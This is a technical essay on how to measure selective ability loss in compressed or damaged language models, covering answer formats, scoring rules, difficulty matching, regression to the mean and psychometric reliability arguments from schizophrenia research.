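It would be too strict to ignore everything else. Berrington de González and Cox warn that researchers who accept only reversals will overlook interesting interactions, and also that a transformation is a poor choice if nobody can interpret the result. A developer who wants to know which product feature will break first should use percentage points, or whatever unit the users notice. The scale matters more for claims about separate machinery. A researcher who makes one should check whether the same task comes out as more impaired in points, in chance-corrected shares and in log-odds, and if it doesn't, give a reason for trusting one of them. (Log-odds are infinite at 100%, so they need care near the ceiling.)

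### The answer format

Two benchmarks usually differ in how the model has to answer as well as in what they test. Wang and Bagci separate the two by asking the same questions in four answer formats. In the first, the model only ranks a few candidate answers by probability. In the others, it writes the answer alone, writes it inside JSON (a layout that other programs can read), or writes it twice with a comma between. Answers in the last two formats count as correct only if the layout is also exactly right. Wang and Bagci then rescored the same outputs, accepting any response that contained the right answer.

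The table gives each format's median failure rate under random damage, relative to choosing. Under Wang and Bagci's formula, if a format fails 2.5 times as fast as choosing, its score is the choosing score raised to the power 2.5. The score columns use this to show what each format would keep when choosing keeps 90%.

| Format | Rate, strict scoring | Score kept | Rate, content only | Score kept |
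|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among candidates | 1 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Write the answer | 1.5 | 85% | 1.45 | 86% |
| Write it in JSON | 2.5 | 77% | 1.64 | 84% |
| Write it twice | 8 | 43% | 1.93 | 82% |

A researcher who tested one ability by having the model choose an answer and another by having it write the answer twice could thus find a 47-point gap between two equally robust abilities. Compression gave similar rates of 1.4, 2.1 and 6.5. Most of the extra fragility of writing the answer twice disappears when scoring ignores layout. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in this format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer, so about two-thirds of the errors were right answers in the wrong layout. When the model failed to write an answer twice, it could still write the same answer once 69% of the time.

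Function calling also looked more fragile under strict scoring than under content scoring, by a factor of 2.3. Format failures made up 68.4% of the errors caused by damaging the model, and 77.4% of those failures named the right function with the right arguments.

The template does not explain why JSON fails later than the doubled answer, since JSON has more characters that must be exact and should fail sooner. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the intact model's confidence, and none accounted for this. Writing an answer twice may also interfere with working it out. In an early trial, the intact Mistral-7B got the content right on only 25% of simple additions in the doubled format.

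Content scoring is also biased towards written answers, because it accepts a correct answer anywhere in the output. Even so, writing was more fragile than choosing in all eight models. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same difference with other questions in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and tested it on reading-comprehension questions in nine languages. As a share of what each format could lose, the average drop was 0.21 for writing an answer, 0.10 for writing it with four candidates in view, and 0.05 for choosing by probability. When these drops are converted to rates, writing is about four and a half times as fragile as choosing, far more than Wang and Bagci's 1.5. The size of the format effect evidently varies with the task and the model. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8B, choosing declined at least as much as writing.

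Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers an answer's rank rather than erasing it, and their data support this. Where the pruned Qwen3-8B could still choose an answer but not write it, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among possible continuations. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model wrote its most likely answer, but the chance of finding the right answer among ten samples barely changed (57.0% to 56.3%). Random damage also opens gaps between answer formats, although Wen and colleagues say that a uniform drop in quality would leave the gap near zero. Without a random control, their result does not show that pruning specifically impairs the production of answers.

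### When the marking rule decides the result

Even within one format, a researcher has to decide which responses to accept. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, ran 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on twenty order-processing tasks in which a software tool failed once and then worked again. Under one of the five prompts, the 8-bit version was ahead by 28.3 points. It often submitted an unevaluated expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" where the instructions asked for a number, and the scoring program evaluated it. When Hu rescored the same logs with a program that rejected such answers, the 8-bit version fell 15 points behind. Of its 38 original successes, 30 contained an unevaluated expression, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit version. Qwen2.5-7B almost never submitted such expressions, and its results hardly changed.

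The study had only twenty tasks, so the intervals around both figures are wide, but the model's behaviour was identical in the two analyses. Accepting the sums is better for measuring whether a model recovers from a failed tool, and rejecting them is better for predicting how it will do in a system that can't read them.

Marking programs also make mistakes. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared free and structured answers to a set of mathematics problems. The program that extracted the final answers failed more often on structured ones, and manual inspection showed that the structured answers it missed were correct. The structured formats therefore appeared to reduce accuracy more than they did.

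Some responses never reach an answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned a small reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and tested it on hard mathematics problems that the intact model had solved. With 50% of its weights removed, the model still solved 68% of the problems. With 60% removed, it solved 20%, and 72% of its responses never finished reasoning. Among the responses that did finish, accuracy was 84% with 50% of weights removed and 72% with 60% removed, so most of the drop came from responses that didn't finish. The finished problems may well have been the easier ones, so the 72% accuracy probably overstates how much mathematical ability survived.

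Measuring a format's effect on the intact model and subtracting it is unlikely to work, because the effect seems to depend on how much spare ability a model has. In Fan (2026), *Capacity, Not Format*, the undamaged Claude Sonnet scored about the same on hard mathematics problems with JSON (88.7%) as without it (89.3%). The weaker Claude Haiku scored 36.2 points lower with JSON, largely because its answers ran into the length limit. If damage pushes a model towards its limits in the same way, the format will lower scores more as the dose of damage increases.

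### Working rules

- Compare abilities within one answer format. If they need different formats, test each ability in both.
- Report template failures, unfinished responses and wrong answers separately, and publish the marking rule. If two reasonable rules give different results, report both.
- Leave out tasks with too little room above chance. Wang and Bagci required the intact model to score at least 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, which means 40% on a free-answer test, 55% with four options and 70% on yes/no questions. A model that starts at 30% on a four-option test has only five points to lose, and with 300 questions the standard error of that score is already 2.6 points.
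- Leave out the same tasks for every model. When Hu scored each version of Llama only on the tasks it could do without a tool failure, the 4-bit version was 17.5 points ahead under the prompt described above. On the nine tasks that both versions could do, they were equal.
- Show the score at every dose. Wang and Bagci fitted their rates only to chance-corrected scores between 3% and 97%, because scores outside that range contain little information about how fast a task is failing. A task that stays near its baseline while comparable tasks fall to chance is much better evidence of sparing than one unchanged score after mild damage.

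## Matching tasks on difficulty

Even after researchers correct scores for chance and answer format, two tasks may differ in how sensitive they are to any damage to the model. The usual remedy is to choose tasks of equal difficulty, but this can be defined in several ways. Two tasks could count as equally difficult if the intact model scores the same on both, if it gives right answers the same margin over wrong ones, or if random damage lowers performance on both at the same rate. Tasks matched by one definition often differ by another. Equal intact accuracy is the easiest to arrange, but it predicts the effects of damage least well.

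### What a score of 70% leaves out

A score only counts right answers, while the answer margin measures how close the model came to giving a wrong one. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, in the intact model. At a margin of 2.3, the right answer is about ten times as probable as the most probable wrong answer, and at 0.1 it is only about 10% more probable. A negative margin means that a wrong answer is more probable than the right one.

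Suppose the intact model scores 70% on two sets of yes/no questions. In the first, the secure set, every margin is 4 where the model is right and −4 where it is wrong. In the second, the set of near-ties, the margins are 0.5 and −0.5. Damage then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each margin.

| Question set | Margins | Intact score | Damaged score | Chance-corrected score |
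|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 4 and −4 | 70% | 69% | 95% |
| Near-ties | 0.5 and −0.5 | 70% | 54% | 20% |

The damage disturbed both sets equally, but a researcher who had matched them on accuracy would report that it spared one ability and nearly eliminated the other.

Quantization also changes real models' close decisions first. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compares the answers of ten models before and after quantization. It measures uncertainty by how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers with uncertainty above 0.66 changed 10 to 20% of the time, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time on most question sets. Tuning models to be less certain before quantization increased the number of answers that changed, which suggests that the uncertainty itself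 is a cause. The questions test for social bias rather than ability, so these results don't show which abilities decline.

### Accuracy and margin as predictors

Wang and Bagci measured the mean margin of each of their 16 tasks in the intact models, then compared it with the task's fragility, the rate at which its chance-corrected score falls as the dose rises. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. Intact accuracy predicted fragility less well than margin did in six of seven models.

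They also asked why different models lose the same tasks first. The median correlation between models' task fragilities was 0.946. If the models agree because they have large margins on the same tasks, then subtracting the part of fragility that the margin predicts should reduce the correlation. It fell to 0.678, while subtracting the part that intact accuracy predicts lowered it only to 0.921. The remaining correlation of 0.678 means that tasks also differ in some way that models share and the margin doesn't capture.

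The accuracy predictions described earlier provide a more practical test, because Wang and Bagci also made them from intact accuracy and from the margin.

| Basis of the prediction | Typical error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every task declines equally | 0.200–0.213 |
| Intact accuracy | 0.185–0.205 |
| Answer margin, with format effects from other models | 0.133–0.142 |
| Fragility under random damage, from other model families | 0.117–0.125 |
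| Fragility under random damage, same model | 0.110–0.118 |

Predictions from intact accuracy were barely better than predictions made with no information about the tasks. Format effects alone gave errors of 0.171 to 0.175, so they explain some of the margin's advantage, but the margin itself accounts for a good part of the improvement.

Wang and Bagci's explanation of their formula, that damage changes an answer once the disturbance exceeds its margin, also suggests how fast fragility should rise as the margin shrinks. If the disturbance has typical size *σ*, a question's chance of surviving depends only on the ratio of its margin to *σ*. For a whole task with typical margin *μ*, the chance-corrected score *c* is then some function of *μ*/*σ*. The formula from the random-damage experiments, −log *c* = *n* · *h*, requires this function to split into a task part *n* and a dose part *h*. Only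 a power of the ratio splits that way, which gives

*n* ∝ *μ*^(−*β*) and *h* ∝ *σ*^*β*.

Across the eight models, the estimates of *β* had a median of 1.95 and ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. When *β* is 2, halving a task's margin makes it fail four times as fast.

The argument depends on its assumptions, and normally distributed shifts don't produce an exact power law. In the example above, the near-ties fail 35 times as fast as the secure set at the dose shown, but only 6 times as fast if the noise doubles. Wang and Bagci call the analysis exploratory and have registered a test on two further models.

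The margin can match tasks only within one model, because its scale varies between models. Task averages ranged from 11 to 42 in Qwen2.5-14B and from −1 to 17 in Llama-3.2-3B. A broad ability also has no single margin. Questions about the capitals of well-known countries had one of the four largest margins in every model and were among the last to fail, while knowledge questions from the academic benchmark MMLU had middling margins and failed earlier than the average task. Whether fact recall looks more fragile than another ability therefore depends heavily on which facts the researcher picks.

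### Harder versions of the same task

Instead of matching two tasks, a researcher can hold the task fixed and vary its difficulty. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this with language models in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*. They used RoBERTa, an older model that needs extra training on each task (fine-tuning). They set its smallest weights to zero (pruning), fine-tuned the remaining weights on varying amounts of data, and compared the result with an unpruned RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same data. Less data made the task harder to learn, and pruning then reduced performance more relative to the unpruned model.

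They also found the same order on Vicuna-7B when they varied difficulty by changing the number of answer options, the length of the passage containing the answer, or the number of worked examples in the prompt. The model could lose up to 14% of its weights without any drop in performance when the prompt had five examples, but not when it had none. Yin and colleagues concluded that the small weights, though they seem useless, hold knowledge that difficult tasks need. Quantization did not produce such a clear order.

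It is believable that harder versions suffer first, but this doesn't show that small weights have a special role. If the model has smaller margins on harder versions, almost any damage would harm its performance on them first. The scoring also exaggerates some of the differences, because Yin and colleagues divided the drop by the intact score without correcting for chance. For the same loss of ability, a test with more options therefore looks more fragile, because guessing adds less to its score. Quantization may have shown no order because it did too little harm, since some settings slightly improved the scores.

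Later work has made the same observation but explained it differently. Wang and Bagci made their addition task harder by adding more numbers to the sum. Each extra number made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage they could compare. Their damage included random noise and random zeroing, so the effect doesn't depend on removing small weights.

*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt baseline accuracy as the measure of difficulty. The study pruned and retrained four Qwen models, then tested them on requests to control household devices. The unpruned models had similarly high accuracy on simple requests and on impossible ones, which they should refuse, but accuracy on the simple requests fell faster as more of the model was pruned. Accuracy on requests of medium complexity started much lower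 but fell about as fast as on simple ones (7.2 points per additional 10% pruned, compared with 7.7 for simple requests).

Part of the explanation is that the pruned models increasingly refused requests whether or not they could carry them out. The intact Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the requests it could have carried out. With half the model pruned, this rose to 56.2% under one method and 80.8% under another, and the second model still withheld action on 99.9% of the impossible requests. Its score on impossible requests looked robust because it was refusing most requests of both kinds. Matching tasks on the intact model's accuracy can't detect this, so Zhang and colleagues had to test both kinds of request.

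### How matching on survival can hide a real difference

Fragility under random damage predicts compression losses best, so it may seem natural to match tasks on it. For a single question, the corresponding measure is survival, the share of damaged versions of the model that still answer the question correctly. Wang and Bagci found that survival under random damage predicted which capitals and science facts compression would remove, with median rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 for the three compression methods. This relationship is stronger than the agreement between single kinds of damage reported earlier, probably in part because the survival measure pools four kinds of damage and many runs.

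Matching on survival is a problem because survival is itself a result of damage. Matching on survival under the lesion being tested would be circular, because it selects questions by the outcome. Matching on survival under random damage is safer, but it can still remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions about capital cities, 50 by recalling the capital and 50 by guessing the country's largest city. After random damage, it still answers 40% of the recalled questions and 80% of the guessed ones correctly. It also retains 80% of its correct answers on addition, the comparison task. Matching the tasks on these retention rates keeps the 50 guessed questions and drops the 50 recalled ones. A lesion that destroys recall but leaves the guessing rule intact will then appear to have no effect on the capitals task, although it removes half of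 the model's correct answers.

The same problem arises in a less extreme form if recall is fragile because its machinery is small and has no backup. Matching on survival hides this fragility, which is a real property of the ability. The fragility would not by itself prove that recall has separate machinery, but it would matter to a researcher studying how the model is organized.

Matching on survival does suit the narrower question of whether a lesion does anything that random damage does not. A sensible approach is to match on properties of the intact model for the main comparison, then repeat it with questions matched on survival, measured in runs with random damage that are not used elsewhere in the study. If the difference disappears in the second comparison, the researcher should inspect the questions that matching discarded before concluding that there was no real difference.

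### Matching question by question

Two tasks with the same average margin can have very different spreads, so matching single questions is better than matching averages. The steps are simple:

1. Ask the intact model every question in the format of the final test, and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Record each remaining question's margin and, for recalled facts, how often the answer occurs in a large body of text.
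3. Pair each question from one task with a question from the other that has similar values, and drop questions without a partner.
4. Compare the losses within pairs at every dose, next to the losses under random damage.

The margin works less well here than it does for whole tasks. When the model chose among candidates on SciQ, a set of science questions, a question's margin correlated with its survival at 0.55 to 0.66. When the model wrote the answer, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.27. For predicting which written facts compression would remove, it was 0.09 to 0.13. A written answer competes with anything else the model might write, but the margin that Wang and Bagci used covers only three or so listed candidates. They also tried computing the margin over the tokens the model has to write, but on whole tasks this version predicted almost nothing about which would fail first within a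 format.

Answer frequency works better for written facts. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and compared the counts with survival among questions the intact model got right. Rarer answers failed first, with median correlations of 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ. The effect remained when they held the answer's length or margin constant. The correlation was only 0.08 for a task in which the model copied a code from the prompt, as one would expect if frequency matters only for stored facts. Researchers can therefore use frequency to match two recall tasks, but not to match a recall task with one whose answers are in the prompt. In that case, they can only report results for common and rare facts separately.

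Researchers who sort facts by rarity also have to choose whether to measure the rarity of the entity asked about or of the answer. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped questions by the popularity of the entity. The compressed models were still more accurate on famous entities, but they often kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. Obscure facts thus seemed to be spared, whereas Wang and Bagci found the opposite for rare answers.

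An obscure question can have a common answer. A village in India may be little known, but "India" is an easy word for a model to produce. For the capitals, Wang and Bagci could separate the rarity of the question from the rarity of the answer. The capital's frequency predicted survival when they held the country's frequency constant (0.48 to 0.70), but the country's frequency predicted little when they held the capital's frequency constant (−0.22 to 0.18).

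The way of scoring may also contribute. Wu and colleagues divided each group's accuracy after compression by its accuracy before:

retention = compressed accuracy / intact accuracy

This counts questions that the model got wrong before compression and right afterwards. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about famous entities and 1,000 about obscure ones, and the model answers 450 and 150 of them correctly before compression. Compression removes half of the famous facts it knew and 60% of the obscure ones. The compressed model also falls back on common answers, which happen to be right for 4% of the questions it used to miss.

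| Group | Right before | Still right | Newly right | Retention | Known facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous entities | 450 | 225 | 22 | 55% | 50% |
| Obscure entities | 150 | 60 | 34 | 63% | 40% |

The obscure group looks better preserved even though it lost a larger share of what the model knew. Wang and Bagci did not reanalyse Wu and colleagues' data, so it is not known whether this happened in practice. Checking should be easy, because Wu and colleagues already identified the questions each model answered correctly before compression and wrongly afterwards. They would only have to divide the number of these questions by the number answered correctly before compression.

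### Facts that other models know

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, used another way to judge how firmly a model holds a fact. They asked four models the same 2,000 trivia and search-engine questions. For each question a model got right, they counted how many of the other three also got it right. They then rounded the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, to four bits.

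Models lost 43 to 51% of the questions that no other model could answer. Of the questions that all the others could also answer, three models lost 6 to 9%, and Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of the four, lost 19%. Qwen3-1.7B's rate for the first group is based on only 18 questions. Each model also correctly answered 44 to 58 questions it had previously missed, about 3 to 5% of its earlier errors, so the 4% in the example above is realistic.

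A model's own uncertainty seems to explain little of why it loses more of the questions that other models miss. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured each intact model's confidence as the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, using the most probable of up to five accepted wordings, and divided the questions into four groups by confidence. Within each group, the models lost 38 to 56% of the questions that no other model knew and 9 to 12% of those that all knew. In a regression with both measures, each additional model that knew the answer multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46, and confidence added little.

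They take this as a sign that the count reflects how robustly a model stores a fact, not how confident it is. That may be right, but the control uses the probability of the correct answer, not its margin over the best wrong answer. A correct answer with a probability of 30% is secure if the next most likely answer has 2%, but easily displaced if that answer has 29%. The count of other models might matter partly because it tracks the margin better than the confidence score does. A regression that included the margin would help test this.

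The pattern also isn't specific to quantization. Random noise of the same overall size as one setting's rounding error made Llama-3.2-3B miss 506 of the 777 questions it got right when intact, compared with 227 for the rounding itself. Like the rounding, the noise removed the less widely known facts first. The count is useful for matching because it requires neither damaging a model nor access to training data. Its main weakness is that it partly measures luck, since a question that only one model in four gets right is more likely to be one that model guessed.

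### Lucky answers drop out on any retest

Keeping only the questions that the intact model gets right creates its own bias. Suppose a model faces 400 four-option questions, knows the answers to 200, and guesses at random on the rest. It guesses about 50 correctly, so the researcher keeps about 250 questions and records a baseline of 100%. Then suppose mild damage changes the model's guesses but leaves its knowledge in place. The model still gets the 200 known answers right, but it gets only about a quarter of the 50 lucky guesses right, or 12 or 13. Its score falls to about 85% with no loss of ability.

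Scores chosen for being high tend to be lower the next time because part of what made them high was luck, an effect called regression to the mean. If the comparison task requires free-form answers, where lucky guesses are rare, its score stays close to 100%, and the researcher finds a 15-point dissociation that comes entirely from the selection.

Lucky answers can usually be found by asking each question again with the options in a different order, since a model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat it if the wording is unchanged. If the researcher keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in four independent orders, a question answered by random guessing has a 1 in 256 chance of being kept, and fewer than one of the 200 guessed questions should remain. Wang and Bagci did something similar with the capitals, keeping a country only if the intact model answered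 all of its questions correctly. This won't remove every question the model gets right without knowing the answer, since a model that always names the most famous city may be right in every order. The researcher can instead keep all 250 questions and test the intact model again with the options in a new order. Its score, about 85%, is then the right baseline for the damaged model's score.

Pairing on margin has the same problem, because a measured margin depends partly on the wording of the question. Suppose the average margin is 1 on task I and 4 on task II, and a fifth of the variation in measured margins within each task comes from wording. A researcher pairs questions with a measured margin of 2.5. That is unusually high for task I and unusually low for task II, on average partly because of wording, so the real margins average 2.2 and 2.8. If fragility is inversely proportional to the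 square of the margin, the task I questions will fail about 1.6 times as fast as the task II questions paired with them.

Averaging each margin over several wordings reduces the error. The researcher can also pair questions using half of the wordings and check that the pairs still match on the other half. The error grows with the difference between the tasks' average margins, so if the margins of two tasks barely overlap, comparing their full curves of score against dose is better than matching them.

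## Matching tasks on reliability and discriminating power

Two tasks can be equally difficult and still differ in how sensitive they are to a loss of ability. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman ran into this problem in research on schizophrenia. Patients tend to do worse than healthy people on almost every test, so investigators looked for tests on which patients were unusually far behind and treated these as clues to what had gone wrong. The findings often contradicted each other. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), the Chapmans recalled coming to suspect that some of the findings, including their own, reflected only a generalized deficit, a tendency to do somewhat worse at everything.

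In a 1973 paper, Chapman and Chapman argued that when two tests differ in reliability, the more reliable one will show the larger deficit in the weaker group. They thought such artifacts obscured the results of most of the several dozen studies published each year on differential deficits (larger deficits on some tasks than on others). They later extended the warning to studies of brain-damaged patients and to many others in which accuracy varies with the subjects or the conditions. Damaging a language model also changes its accuracy, so the same problem can arise there.

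### Why the better test shows the bigger gap

Test theory treats an observed score as the sum of a true score, which is the average a person would get over many equivalent versions of the test, and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from their true scores:

reliability = true-score variance / observed variance

In 1978 the Chapmans suggested measuring discriminating power by the true-score variance, which is the reliability multiplied by the observed variance.

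Suppose patients' true scores average 0.8 standard deviations below those of healthy people on each of two tests. The researcher can't observe true scores, so they divide the gap by the standard deviation of the observed scores, which is larger because it includes error. This multiplies the standardized gap by the square root of the test's reliability.

| | Test I | Test II |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.9 | 0.4 |
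| True gap, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Observed gap, in standard deviations | 0.8 × √0.9 = 0.76 | 0.8 × √0.4 = 0.51 |
| Observed gap in points, if observed scores have a standard deviation of 10 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The patients are equally impaired on both tests, but a researcher could easily report a specific deficit in the ability that test I measures. Unequal variance makes the problem worse. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points on test I and 5 points on test II, the gaps are 11.4 and 2.5 points. Converting the scores to standard deviation units removes the effect of unequal variance but not that of unequal reliability.

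The Chapmans noted that, other things being equal, the tests with the greatest reliability and variance tend to consist of items of medium difficulty. An item that half the subjects get right has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.05 for an item that 95% get right, so it can distinguish better between them.

### The remedy, and when an unmatched result still counts

Chapman and Chapman proposed matching the two tests on reliability, on the shape of the score distribution, and on the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty. A researcher starts with more items than needed and discards some until the tests match. Chapman and Chapman recommended using only healthy subjects for this step, because including the patients could hide a deficit they really have, much as matching questions on survival can hide a fragile ability in a model.

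By their argument, an unmatched result is still informative if the larger deficit falls on the *less* discriminating test, because the artifact then makes the observed difference smaller. Suppose patients are 0.5 standard deviations behind on the test with reliability 0.9 and 0.6 behind on the test with reliability 0.4. Dividing by the square roots of the reliabilities gives estimated true gaps of 0.53 and 0.95, so the correction widens the difference. A general deficit also cannot easily explain a weaker group doing *better* on one of the tests, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce.

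The usual alternative to matching is a control task, which requires everything the experimental task does except the ability of interest. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, warn that the experimental task may still discriminate better than the control.

Green, Horan and Sugar (2012), in *Has the Generalized Deficit Become the Generalized Criticism?*, complain that critics often raise this objection where it doesn't apply. It doesn't apply, for example, to a study that claims only that some ability has fallen, because such a study makes no comparison between tests that unequal discriminating power could distort.

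In schizophrenia, the general deficit is large. *General and specific cognitive deficits in schizophrenia* (2008) compared 148 patients with 157 healthy people on 17 measures and attributed about 64% of the variance related to diagnosis to a general factor, with small specific effects. Sheffield, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *Common and specific cognitive deficits in schizophrenia*, still found group differences on individual tasks after removing the variance that the tasks shared. The artifact can therefore explain much, but not all, of an apparent pattern.

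### Difficulty, true-score variance and their critics

Many researchers who took up the Chapmans' advice assumed that harder tasks discriminate better, often without measuring discriminating power. Two studies of verbal fluency tasks, in which people produce as many words as they can from a category or with a given sound, showed that an easier task can discriminate better than a harder one.

Adding a second number to the logistic curve described earlier makes the distinction explicit. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this two-parameter version to language models. Each question has a discrimination *a* as well as a difficulty *b*, and a model of ability *θ* answers correctly with probability

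1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The table shows what happens to four questions when a model's ability falls from 0 to −1.

| Question | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Chance of a right answer | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sharp | −1 | 2 | 88% to 50% | 38 |
| Middling, sharp | 0 | 2 | 50% to 12% | 38 |
| Middling, blunt | 0 | 0.5 | 50% to 38% | 12 |
| Hard, blunt | 1 | 0.5 | 38% to 27% | 11 |

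The two middling questions are equally difficult for the intact model, but one loses three times as many points as the other.

True-score variance is also a weaker guide to discriminating power than the Chapmans hoped. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) simulated free-response and forced-choice tests taken by two groups of different ability, and varied the tests' difficulty, reliability, observed variance and number of items. True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variance in an ideal index of discriminating power, which could be computed because the simulation set the abilities. The result does not contradict the Chapmans' main point that unequal tests create false deficits, but it does mean that two tests with equal true-score variance may still be unequal. One problem is that true-score variance depends on the scoring scale. Making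 a test four times as long multiplies it by sixteen if a researcher counts right answers, but does not change it if scores are percentages.

Matching tasks in healthy subjects can also fail because a test's reliability can differ between groups. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* examined the AX-CPT, a test of attention and control, and found that on some kinds of trial it was significantly less reliable in healthy people than in patients with schizophrenia. Similarly, two benchmarks could be well matched on intact models, where scores bunch near the top, but badly matched on damaged ones.

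Other critics reject matching itself. *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies* (2001) objects that psychometric matching neglects the processes the tasks involve. Two tests with identical statistics may each depend on several processes, so a larger deficit on one doesn't show which process is impaired. A process-oriented researcher instead works out what pattern of scores a particular impairment should produce, and looks for conditions in which a general deficit would produce a different pattern. The pruned OPT-30B's improvement at using an invented answer from its prompt is a result of this kind. It would be stronger evidence if a theory of what pruning removes had predicted it.

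The kinds of errors can also be informative when the number of errors is not. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compared perturbed models with people who had lost language after brain injury. The models reproduced mildly affected patients well, since these patients mostly chose a word with the wrong meaning or gave no response. They could not reproduce severely affected patients, who mostly made errors of sound. Models and patients agreed more closely on which items were difficult when the words were long (a correlation of 0.66, against 0.42 for short words), but the patients' pronunciation broke down gradually, while the models collapsed. On difficulty alone, the long words would have looked like the best match. The paper concludes that the models lack phonological processing. This conclusion does not depend on one test being more reliable than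 another.

Vision researchers often vary a property of the stimulus and find the level, or threshold, at which a person's performance reaches a set criterion, rather than comparing scores at a single level of difficulty. *Windows to the soul*, a review of such methods in schizophrenia research, explains that the slope of the curve relating performance to stimulus level indicates how reliable the threshold is. The nearest equivalent for models is the dose of damage at which the score on a task falls to half its baseline. If the score near that point drops 40 points each time the dose doubles, an error of 3 points shifts the threshold by less than a tenth of a doubling, compared with almost a third if the score drops only 10 points per doubling. Studies that compare tasks by the damage they tolerate should therefore report the slopes too.

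### What plays the part of the subjects

The Chapmans' arithmetic applies unchanged to language models, because it requires only subjects that differ in ability and tests that measure that ability with error. There is little evidence on whether it explains any published dissociation in a language model. Wang and Bagci measured how much damaged copies of one model differ from each other, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* offers a way to estimate how well each question distinguishes stronger intact models from weaker ones. No one seems to have measured how reliably two benchmarks rank damaged copies of the same model, or whether the less reliable benchmark makes the damage look milder. Until someone does, unequal reliability is a reason to check a claim of selective damage but not to reject it.

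A single intact model isn't enough to measure a task's reliability, because reliability concerns differences between subjects. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will repeat its score exactly, but that doesn't show that the task is reliable. Measuring reliability requires a source of variation, and there are two main candidates.

Copies of one model, damaged at random with different seeds and doses, are the better choice for a claim about a lesion in that model. They resemble the reference population that Bates and colleagues recommend for neuropsychology, a large group of unselected patients at risk for the deficits being studied. A task's reliability depends heavily on how much the damage varies across the copies. On a test of 300 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.25/300), or about 2.9 points. If the true accuracies of the damaged copies have a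 standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/(100 + 8.3) = 0.92. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, because the copies are about equally damaged, the reliability is 4/(4 + 8.3) = 0.32. Both figures slightly underestimate reliability because all the copies answer the same questions. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* reports a split-half reliability above 0.998, meaning that two halves of its data agreed almost perfectly, but a figure for a whole study does not show whether each task can separate copies with similar amounts of damage.

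The other candidate is different model families, which show which questions are hard for models in general. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) estimates a question's difficulty for one model from the share of the *other* models that answer it correctly, so the model under study does not influence its own difficulty scores. Correctness on individual questions correlated at 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models, which supports the method as a rough guide. The method could be used to match the spread of item difficulty, as the Chapmans advised. The paper also gives an example of how to proceed when matching is impossible. Models averaged 62% on its English questions and 48% on its questions in Indian languages, but the two sets came from different benchmarks, so the paper compares questions of similar difficulty and does not attribute the gap to language alone.

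Model families differ in training as well as ability, and a benchmark that separates strong families from weak ones may not separate mild from severe damage within a single family. The number of subjects also depends on the claim. Fifty damaged copies of Llama count as fifty subjects for a claim about Llama but as one for a claim about language models in general.

### Sampling error, and what more questions can't fix

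Bates and colleagues distinguish measurement error from real differences between individuals in a population, either of which can make a double dissociation unreliable. Both affect model studies, but they need different remedies.

Asking more questions reduces measurement error but does little about the differences between damaged copies, which in Wang and Bagci's experiments were far too large to come from the choice of 300 questions. Averaging over runs helps much more. If those differences are roughly normally distributed, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the standard error of the average is about 7 points with three seeds and 3 points with nineteen.

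Random error leaves the average loss in points unchanged, but it distorts comparisons between tasks when researchers divide a loss by its spread or test whether it is statistically significant. Suppose a lesion lowers accuracy by 8 points, from just above 50%, on two tasks, one with 1,000 questions and the other with 100. If the scores before and after damage are treated as independent, the standard errors of the losses are about 2.2 and 7.1 points. The loss is statistically significant only on the longer task, but it would be a mistake to report that the shorter task was spared.

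Comparing the answers question by question makes better use of the data than comparing two percentages. Suppose a model gets 210 of 300 questions right when intact and 180 when damaged, a loss of 10 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.9 points. But both versions answered the same questions, and most answers probably didn't change. If the damaged model lost 34 right answers and gained 4, the standard error of the loss is

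√(34 + 4 − 30²/300) / 300 = 2.0 points.

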